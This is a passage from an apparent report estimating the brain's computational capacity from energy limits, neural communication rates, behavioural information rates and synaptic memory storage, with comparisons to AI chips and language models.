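The calculation also assumes that all 20 watts go to erasing bits. Loose estimates suggest that about 40% of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins and fats. Excluding that energy would lower the ceiling only to 4 × 10^21.

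### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid erasing bits by using reversible operations, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Adding 58 and 23 to get 81 is irreversible, because many pairs of numbers add to 81. If the computer keeps the 58 along with the answer, it can recover the 23, which makes the addition reversible. It can clear its intermediate results by copying the final answer and then running the calculation backwards.

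In theory, a computer can do any calculation without erasing bits, and Carlsmith's understanding is that this would need only modestly more time and circuitry. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous number of FLOP, but it need not erase any bits, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number. The Landauer limit can therefore cap F only if brains erase a lot of bits.

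There are good reasons to think the brain's computations discard information. A neuron resets its membrane potential after each spike, erasing the built-up voltage. Riedel also noted that someone deciding which way to dodge a flying rock has to reduce the information in trillions of photons to "left" or "right". These examples show that the brain discards information, but not that it discards a bit for every useful operation.

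Hardware constraints suggest that the brain does not rely mainly on reversible computing. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and engineers have not built a useful one on a large scale. Michael Frank, who works on such machines, expects them to need far more precise engineering than today's best devices. Brains are warm and noisy, and they move chemicals by diffusion, which is irreversible. Frank still thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible, and Paul Christiano pointed out that evolution could have used reversible operations from the start if they had been available.

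### Physics that the brain gets for free

The assumption that one FLOP is enough for each erased bit can fail even if the brain erases many bits. When two synapses let current into a neuron, the currents add up without any extra circuitry, while a digital computer has to calculate the sum. More complicated physical processes can take far more arithmetic to simulate, however little energy they use. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^43 FLOPS for tracking every molecule is 21 orders of magnitude above the ceiling, but the two figures do not conflict because the ceiling is meant to cover only the brain's useful work.

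*Energetics of the brain and AI* divides the brain's possible bit erasures among 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. With the corrected Landauer limit, each synapse could erase up to 8.4 million bits per second. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for each synapse would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, so if each FLOP erased 8 bits, a 20-watt computer at body temperature could not run the model for every synapse. Sandberg took a similar comparison as a sign that synapses are fairly efficient. But it may only show that the model is an inefficient way to describe them, since Izhikevich's model needs about a hundredth as much arithmetic.

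Carlsmith's most convincing argument for an upper limit relies on the energy in ATP much more than on the Landauer limit. Each ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit, so the brain's 20 watts corresponds to about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would put F below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is a judgement about how cells compute, so its reliability depends on the neuroscience behind it.

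### How far neurons are above the limit

Measurements of cells support the view that neurons use much more energy than physics requires. In a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites, Simon Laughlin and colleagues recorded from cells in blowfly eyes and worked out how much ATP the cells used to transmit a known amount of information. The table compares these results with Lennie's estimate for a human spike.

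| Event | ATP molecules | Energy as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Using one ATP molecule | 1 | 36 |
| Sending one bit across a synapse in a fly's eye | 10^4 | 4 × 10^5 |
| Sending one bit within a cell in a fly's eye | 10^6 to 10^7 | 4 × 10^7 to 4 × 10^8 |
| One spike in a human cortical neuron | 2.4 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^10 |

The last row understates the efficiency of neurons because each spike reaches thousands of synapses. Lennie assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, so each synaptic event uses about 5 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

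Sandberg used a different measure of how much information neurons lose. In a network of simple model neurons, small uncertainties about the starting state grow until nobody could tell what that state was. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that such a network loses about one bit per spike. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons spiked once per second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, which would require 3 × 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit. The brain uses nearly 11 orders of magnitude more. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound because it comes from one simple model and leaves out processes inside the cells.

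We can also estimate the brain's computation from what its signals actually cost. Merkle calculated in 1989 that a nerve signal uses 5 × 10^-15 joules to pass each node of Ranvier, a gap in an axon's insulation where the signal is renewed. If 10 watts are available for signalling, the brain can afford:

10 / (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 such steps per second

Merkle thought this was about equal to the number of synaptic operations and estimated 10^13 to 10^16 per second. His estimate is more informative than the Landauer ceiling because it is based on the energy used by a real biological event. But it again requires deciding how many FLOP each event should count as.

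### Where the energy goes

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). In infants, the brain uses closer to half of the body's energy.

Most detailed energy budgets come from rodents. In one that Carlsmith cites, by Clare Howarth and colleagues (2012), 44% of the cortex's energy goes to synapses, 16% to spikes, 15% to maintaining resting voltages and 25% to housekeeping. David Attwell and Laughlin's influential 2001 budget for rat grey matter gave spikes a larger share.

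*Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* explains part of the difference. In the squid giant axon, much of the current that produces a spike cancels out, so the spike is only 25% efficient, compared with about 80% in mouse cortical neurons. With this correction, Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget supports an average of 6.8 spikes per second instead of 4.

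If the same correction applies to Lennie's human energy budget, it has a smaller effect, because only a third of the energy of a human spike goes to sending it along the axon. The sustainable firing rate would rise from 0.16 to about 0.21 Hz.

*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. This amount stays nearly constant as the brain develops, even though the density of synapses changes greatly, which suggests that the number of synapses largely determines how much energy the cortex needs.

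Researchers have also tried to separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for sending signals. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) counts spikes and related processes as communication and finds that long-distance communication takes more than 20 times as much energy as computation. *Brain power*, a commentary on the version published in *PNAS*, notes that this approach divides the energy budget according to what the energy achieves, whereas earlier budgets divided it according to cell function.

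If only the 0.2 watts used for computation count, the Landauer ceiling for the cortex falls to 7 × 10^19 erasures per second. Levy and Calvert estimate that each neuron handles a little over 7 bits per second, using about 10^8 times the minimum energy per bit. But the split between computation and communication depends on how they define computation. A synapse both delivers a signal and changes its strength, so someone else could reasonably count part of the communication energy as computation.

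### Molecular "bio-ops"

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count something much smaller than a synaptic event. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. In the brain they count each neurotransmitter molecule that a synapse releases or binds:

10^11 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 10^3 synapses × 10^4 molecules = 10^19 per second

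This is not an estimate of F, because the 10,000 molecules released at a synapse act together and a model can usually represent them with a single number. Lloyd and Reilly get 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second when they count the firing of neurons or synapses instead, and a few times 10^12 when they count the information in spikes. Their average of 10 Hz is more than the brain's energy supply can support. With the central estimate's 3 × 10^14 synapses and 0.3 Hz, the brain would perform about 9 × 10^17 bio-ops per second.

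By the same measure, the whole body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about the same as the number of logical operations per second in all the world's digital computers. Most of this activity, like most of the proteins in Thagard's count, only keeps cells alive.

### Operations per joule

The size of the efficiency gap between brains and computers depends on F, though people often say that brains are far more efficient. The table shows operations per second divided by power. The 2,000 watts for a Rubin chip is a round number assumed for illustration. The brain's three rows use the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the central estimate and the top of the range.

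| System | FLOP/s | Watts | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^18 | 42 million | 5 × 10^10 |
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 10^14 | 300 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,000 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Brain, low | 10^13 | 20 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, central | 2 × 10^15 | 20 | 10^14 |
| Brain, high | 10^17 | 20 | 5 × 10^15 |

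By the central estimate, the brain is about 50 times as efficient as a Rubin chip working with 16-bit numbers and six times as efficient as one working with 4-bit numbers. By the low estimate, the chip is more efficient. The chip figures assume peak speeds and leave out the power for cooling and other equipment.

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that this implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, at the 25 nanojoules per operation then typical of the world's computers. He wrote that choosing a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". At the efficiency assumed here for a Rubin chip with 16-bit numbers, 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take 200 megawatts, and the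 central estimate of F would take one kilowatt.

Comparing the energy used by single events is more revealing. Sandberg cites an estimate by Karlheinz Meier that sending a signal across a synapse takes about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules). *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip. If a synaptic event counts as one addition, the brain and the chip are about equally efficient at arithmetic. But fetching the two numbers from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

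Brains largely avoid this energy use because a synapse stores its weight where it uses it. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* describes attempts to do the same with neuromorphic chips, which keep memory close to the processor and work only when a signal arrives. Companies already sell some for cameras and sensors, but Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. Ordinary chips can also save energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it, which is easier in the dense arithmetic of AI models than in a simulation of scattered spikes.

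### Whether the brain is close to the best possible design

Jacob Cannell argued in an online essay on brain efficiency that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy use, given the energy needed to make operations reliable and to send signals along wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects the thermodynamic part of this argument. The brain is far from optimal when measured against the Landauer limit alone. At that limit, 20 watts divided among 3 × 10^14 synapses would let each one erase nearly 3 megabytes per second, but in the central estimate each receives a spike only about once every three seconds.

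Cannell's case is stronger if the brain is compared with what a designer could achieve using cells. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Larger-than-normal currents at this synapse would transmit more information, but both larger and smaller currents would transmit less per unit of energy. Theoretical work suggests that low firing rates and unreliable synapses save energy in the same way.

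These results show only that evolution tuned the parts it had, so better parts may still be possible. An electronic synapse, for instance, would not have to pump ions back across a membrane. Biology also does not always operate millions of times above the Landauer limit. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Christopher Kempes and colleagues, which found that cells use only about ten times the minimum energy when they build proteins from genetic instructions. If neurons computed with chemistry that efficient, they could do far more computation than one would infer from their spikes and still stay within 20 watts.

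## Communication inside the brain and between brain and world

In the brain simulations described earlier, the arithmetic units spent much of their time waiting for data. The problem is worse in larger computers, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the connections they need to exchange data quickly. Brains may have a similar limit, since they use more energy to send signals than to compute with them.

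The communication method infers how much the brain computes from how much its parts communicate. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and does not vet the results. The main attempt to apply it is AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which argues that communication is easier to estimate than computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals and researchers can count them, but nobody knows what operations the brain performs.

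### Traversed edges per second

TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the score on a supercomputer benchmark called Graph 500. The computer builds a huge random network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). It picks a node, finds all its neighbours, then all their neighbours, and continues until it has reached every node it can. It repeats this search from 64 starting nodes. The search needs hardly any arithmetic, so the computer spends its time looking up scattered memory addresses and passing messages between processors.

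A brain cannot run this benchmark, but AI Impacts treats each neuron as a node, each synapse as an edge, and each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the range is:

(1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1) to (3.2 × 10^14 × 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

In November 2014 the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record of 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the bottom of this range.

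The TEPS calculation counts synaptic events per second, as many estimates based on computation do, so it is less independent of them than AI Impacts suggests. The central estimate uses 9 × 10^13 events per second, which is within the range. Using TEPS removes the need to choose a number of FLOP per event, but the uncertainty about firing rates remains.

The benchmark's networks also differ from brains. Each node has about 32 edges, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron. Random networks are probably harder to search than brains, where many connections are short. But the timing of a spike may carry information that a simple traversal does not.

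The TEPS figure is most useful as a hardware requirement. A computer that simulates every spike at every synapse has to traverse at least this many edges per second, whatever its speed in FLOP/s.

### A borrowed ratio

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two scores of eight supercomputers. On average, they managed 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, the result would be:

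0.18 × 10^14 / (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 10^16 FLOP/s

6.4 × 10^14 / (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts gives a slightly lower range, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16, because it divides by the median ratio of 1.9 instead of the mean. It did not investigate whether the ratio applies to brains.

There is little reason to think that the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s in supercomputers also holds for the brain. A ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s would imply about 590 FLOP per synaptic event, nearly six times the most that Carlsmith allows for transmission. But this figure reflects how much arithmetic hardware engineers put in supercomputers built mainly for scientific calculations, and doesn't describe anything that happens at a synapse or even in the benchmark.

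The ratio also changes as computer designers' priorities change, which should not affect an estimate of the brain. AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature on this topic since 2015. Over ten years, the growth rates given earlier for chips would multiply arithmetic speed by 243, memory speed by about 10 and the capacity of links between chips by about 5. If TEPS scores grew at the same rate as memory or link speeds, the same calculation would now put the top of the brain's range at around 10^19 FLOP/s, at least 20 times the earlier figure.

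### What one axon can carry

An axon's spikes are all about the same size, so it can send information only through when it fires. Suppose that a neuron fires r times per second on average and that the smallest difference in timing that matters is Δτ seconds. If we divide time into slots of that length, each slot contains a spike with probability r × Δτ. When spikes are rare, the most information they can carry, according to *Information processing in living systems* (2014), is:

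log2(e / (r × Δτ)) bits per spike

A neuron that fires three times a second with a precision of one millisecond can send at most log2(e / 0.003), or 9.8 bits, per spike, where e is about 2.718. Rarer spikes can each carry more, because their timing is harder to guess. Doubling the precision adds only one bit per spike.

Real spikes carry less information than the maximum. Researchers can measure how much by varying a stimulus, recording a neuron's spikes, and seeing how accurately they can reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes alone. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites results of 1 to 4 bits per spike and uses 2 as a typical value.

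| Average rate (Hz) | Timing precision | Maximum bits per spike | Maximum bits per second | Bits per second at 2 bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 ms | 9.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 ms | 13.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 ms | 9.8 | 29 | 6 |
| 50 | 1 ms | 5.8 | 290 | 100 |

The last row is for an axon in the optic nerve during strong stimulation. For the cortex, Zheng and Meister assume a few spikes per second and conclude that a single neuron transmits about 10 bits per second. They cite Lennie for the firing rate, but Lennie's best estimate was 0.16 Hz, which would give only 0.3 bits per second.

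With 86 billion neurons at the central estimate's 0.3 Hz, the brain's axons would carry:

8.6 × 10^10 × 0.3 × 2 ≈ 5 × 10^10 bits per second

This is about 6 gigabytes per second. Even if every neuron used one-millisecond timing perfectly, the total would be only about 42 gigabytes per second. The amount of distinct information is probably lower, because many neurons carry overlapping signals.

### The same traffic on an AI cluster

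A computer simulating the brain would have to move far more data than this, because each spike affects thousands of synapses and the computer must look up every one. In the central estimate, 2.6 × 10^10 spikes cause 9 × 10^13 synaptic events each second.

If each synapse takes 4 bytes, for its weight and the identity of the receiving neuron, storing 3 × 10^14 synapses would fill a cluster of 4,000 chips with 0.3 terabytes of fast memory each. Suppose also that a message signaling a spike takes 8 bytes, and that each chip can read 20 terabytes per second from its own memory and receive 0.2 terabytes per second from other chips in the cluster. The chip figures are round numbers chosen to resemble the newest AI hardware.

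| Traffic | Needed (terabytes per second) | Available (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading synapses, whole cluster | 360 | 80,000 |
| Spike messages to each chip, if every chip receives every spike | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Memory is fast enough. Chips fetch data in blocks, but even reading 64 bytes for each 4-byte synapse would use only about 7% of the available memory bandwidth. The network is a tighter constraint, since sending every spike to every chip would use all its capacity. However, the average neuron has only about 3,500 synapses, so its spikes cannot be needed on all 4,000 chips. Placing neurons carefully, as Lu and colleagues did, would cut the traffic further.

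These totals leave out delays. If the simulation advances in one-millisecond steps, the chips have to finish exchanging messages a thousand times per second to keep up with real time, and one slow chip can hold up the rest. A cluster can therefore have enough bandwidth for a brain's traffic and still fail to simulate the brain in real time.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people's senses take in about 10^9 bits of information per second, while their behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second.

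Researchers calculate the information rate of behaviour from how many outcomes a person could have produced and how long the choice took. A fast typist types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key do not count, because they do not change the text.

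Other tasks separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds:

65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second

A shuffled deck of cards has about 2^226 possible orders. A champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

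| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The results span a factor of ten, so "about 10" is a rough summary. Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article on the website of the brain-implant company Paradromics, Angle describes the limit as less than 50 bits per second, which is consistent with every result in the table.

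For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells responsible for most daytime vision. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and a noise level of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for noisy channels gives:

20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second for one cone

270 × 6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second for one eye

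The ratio of sensory input to behaviour is therefore about 10^8, which they call the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio is this large partly because they adjust for the predictability of English but treat every cone as independent, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. Their figure for the eye is therefore the most it could transmit, not what it transmits when someone looks at an ordinary scene.

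The ratio also shrinks if we measure the signal after the retina has processed it. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at no more than 10^8 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 10^7, based on recordings from guinea pigs scaled up to the human retina. Even at 10^7 bits per second, the optic nerve would carry a million times as much information as a typist produces.

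### What the 10 bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply arguing that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Someone walking over rocks while talking keeps adjusting many muscles, and a count of the words would miss these adjustments.

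Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from what we see. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that learning the narrower range of angles took only about 2 bits. This calculation is a reasonable reply to the idea that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it does not answer the objection about movement.

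*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang 2026) explains the gap by separating the choice of an action from its execution. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose only a few turns per second, but each turn involves gripping, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch. The 10 bits cover only the choices. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so it is still unknown whether a faster stream of plans exists inside the brain.

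The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who appears in the paper's acknowledgements, accepts the limit for conscious thought. He told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could bypass it. Neither he nor the critics dispute that tasks such as typing produce very few bits per second.

### Small outputs from large computations

A low output rate puts no upper limit on the computation behind it. In 2019 a team found the two prime factors of a 795-bit number, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 900 years. The answer needs only about 400 bits, because anyone who knows one prime can find the other by division. If we assume, for illustration, that a core performs 10^10 operations per second, the team used about 7 × 10^17 operations for each bit of the answer.

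The table compares this with two examples from earlier sections and with the central estimate for the brain. It assumes that a language model's token carries about 4 bits, since a token represents roughly four characters of English.

| Task | Output (bits) | Operations | Operations per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a photograph with EfficientNet-B2 | 10 | 10^9 | 10^8 |
| Writing one token with 3 × 10^10 active parameters | 4 | 6 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^10 |
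| One second of human behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Factoring a 795-bit number | 400 | 3 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^17 |

The brain's figure lies between those for the language model and the factoring program, so 10 bits per second is compatible with the central estimate and with much lower and higher ones.

Zheng and Meister ask why the parts of the brain that make decisions need so many neurons. A simulated circuit of only 2,000 integrate-and-fire neurons reproduces many results from experiments on decision-making in monkeys, and a fruit fly manages with fewer than 200,000 neurons. By their count, the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They suggest that people may need the extra neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks, such as the 45 steps of making tea.

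They doubt that the brain uses so many neurons to average out noise. One neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole monkey does, and a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the time of an event to within a millisecond. If most neurons are this reliable, a computer would save less computation by replacing groups of them with a single noise-free variable.

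The 2,000-neuron circuit suggests that decisions could take far less computation than the number of neurons in the prefrontal cortex implies. But monkeys in such experiments usually choose between a few simple options, so the circuit is weak evidence of how much computation it takes to write software or review a scientific paper.

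## How much information the brain can store

A computer as fast as the brain would also need enough memory to hold what the brain stores. Estimates of that amount range from about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), which would fit on a compact disc, to more than 10^20 bits. They differ so much because some are based on the number of states synapses can be in, and others on how much people remember.

### Pairs of matching synapses

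Most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories largely in the strengths and arrangement of its synapses. A synapse with n distinguishable strengths can hold up to log2(n) bits, so two strengths allow one bit and 16 allow four.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated n from anatomy in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Stronger synapses have larger dendritic spines, so spine size can stand in for strength. To find out how precisely the brain sets this size, they looked for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so a precise mechanism should give them spines of the same size.

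The team found ten such pairs in a block of rat hippocampus only 6 micrometres wide, and seven more in two other rats. The standard deviation of the two spine head volumes in a pair was typically 8.3% of their mean. It was 39% for spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites.

The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues treated two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which puts neighbouring sizes about 17% apart:

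log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26 sizes

log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

With the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the whole brain could hold:

10^14 × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, or 59 terabytes

10^15 × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10^14 bytes, or 590 terabytes

Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity at about a quadrillion bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. Storing that much at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than most estimates of the number in the brain.

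The count of 26 depends heavily on the largest and smallest spines in the sample. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, showed that adding one very large spine from an earlier study would raise the count to 39. Their revised method sorts the spines into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair and ignores sizes that no spine has. This gives 24 sizes, with a standard error of about 5. A synapse could hold 4.59 bits if all 24 were equally common, but they are not, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits, or 51 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. The revision reused the block with the ten pairs, so it improves the statistics without adding new evidence.

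Other data suggest a lower figure. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) collected measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found an average of 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area. Spine length had 4 to 5 bits but may not store anything useful, since spine neck lengths in Bartol's pairs did not match well.

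Karbowski and Urban also found that spine volumes are almost as varied as they could be for their average size. Efficient storage would produce this pattern, but chance could too, so researchers cannot tell from the sizes alone how much of the capacity holds memories.

### What a network can retrieve

An electron microscope can measure a synapse's size directly, but the brain can use a synapse only by sending spikes through it. Synapses often fail to transmit, so a single spike reveals little about a synapse's exact strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases neurotransmitter 10% of the time would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size as precisely as they observed. This takes 22 minutes at one spike per second, and more than an hour at the 0.3 spikes per second used in the central estimate.

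*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between the information an ideal observer could read from the synapses and the information a network can store and safely retrieve. Theorists study retrieval with models called associative memories, which store a pattern of activity by strengthening the synapses between neurons that are active together. Later, activating some of those neurons brings back the rest of the pattern. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines capacity as the information that the retrieved patterns share with the originals, divided by the number of synapses.

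In the model that John Hopfield published in 1982, each of N neurons connects to all the others, and the network can recall about 0.14N random patterns of N bits each. It has about N² synapses, so its capacity is:

0.14N × N / N² = 0.14 bits per synapse

A model by David Willshaw and colleagues does better by using patterns in which very few neurons are active. Its synapses are either on or off, and each can hold up to 0.69 bits in a very large network. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) works out corrections for smaller networks and checks them against simulations of tens of thousands of neurons.

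These capacities are low because many memories share each synapse and interfere with one another. At 0.14 to 0.69 bits per synapse, the 3 × 10^14 synapses in the central estimate would hold 5 to 26 terabytes. Real neurons could have higher or lower capacities than these simple models.

The brain can also store information by changing which neurons are connected. Specifying one partner out of 1,000 possible neighbours takes about 10 bits, twice as many as specifying the connection's strength. But here too, a network may be able to retrieve much less information than an observer could read. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that theorists have lacked a standard measure of the information in the connections themselves, and proposes one that covers single synapses, pairs and larger groups.

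New memories can overwrite old ones if each synapse has only a few possible strengths, as in the simpler models that Benna and Fusi improved on. Suppose, for illustration, that each new memory resets a random 1% of the synapses. Half of an old memory's synapses will still be untouched after 69 new memories, but each memory leaves only a faint trace. Resetting 50% would make the trace much stronger, but the next memory would erase half of it.

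Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how to get the most storage from synapses that have only a limited number of possible strengths. They found that these synapses can store about as much as synapses with continuous strengths if each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses. That number is similar to the number of synapses per neuron in real brains.

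### What people remember

John von Neumann's estimate starts with the signals that a nervous system receives over a lifetime. He assumed 10^10 neurons, each taking in 14 bits per second for 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

10^10 × 14 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

This estimate treats every neuron as a sense receptor and assumes that the brain never truly forgets anything. Modern figures give a similar amount of traffic, since the 5 × 10^10 bits per second calculated earlier for all the brain's axons would total about 10^20 bits over 60 years. The mistake is assuming that the brain keeps it all. Storing 2.8 × 10^20 bits in 3 × 10^14 synapses would take almost a million bits per synapse.

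In *How Much do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the Landauer limit) measured how much people remember by analysing experiments in which they read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Merkle (1988) describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* After a delay of minutes to days, participants took tests that could detect even vague memories, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. In many cases, a second group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how much people could guess.

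Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read a passage answer 90% of true-or-false questions correctly, while people who did not read it get 50%. By a standard formula, each answer then carries about 0.53 bits of information from the passage. Adding up the information retained and dividing by the study time gives a rate. Landauer found almost exactly 2 bits per second for every kind of material. For someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years, this comes to:

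2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 3 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.4 gigabytes

Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It is still about 160,000 times lower than the 4.7 × 10^14 bits estimated from the spine measurements for 10^14 synapses.

Part of the difference arises because the tests leave out some of what the brain stores. Landauer did not measure how much people store when they learn a skill such as riding a bicycle. Subtracting what people could guess also removes knowledge they already had, such as the great deal they know about language that lets them guess the end of a sentence.

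These omissions probably do not explain the whole gap. Even if people permanently stored 40 bits per second, about the information rate of speech, they would accumulate only about 7 gigabytes in 70 years. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly memorised about 9,000 books. At a million characters per book and 1 bit per character, those books would contain 9 × 10^9 bits, only three times Landauer's lifetime figure.

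The rest of the gap probably comes from how the brain uses its synapses. Many synapses may store copies of the same information, which protects it when synapses fail or neurons die. Synapses also do calculations, so the brain may need the same information in many places. Each small patch of the visual cortex, for example, has to detect edges in its own part of the image, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

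### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure the storage of language models more directly, because they control what the models learn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers invent many people, give each one random attributes, and train models on their biographies. Because the attributes are random, a model has to memorise them rather than infer them. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

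In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 10 million parameters could therefore memorise the details of about 420,000 invented people. Morris and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), separated memorised details from general patterns and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

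The 2-bit limit held even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. An 8-bit parameter has 256 possible values, so counting them would overestimate the knowledge it holds by a factor of four. Counting the possible sizes of a synapse could lead to the same kind of error.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 1.4 × 10^10 bits, nearly five times Landauer's estimate for a human lifetime. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that such a model can hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. At the same rate, Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, could hold about 250 gigabytes.

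But models need a lot of repetition to store this much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model of about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Knowledge and spare capacity

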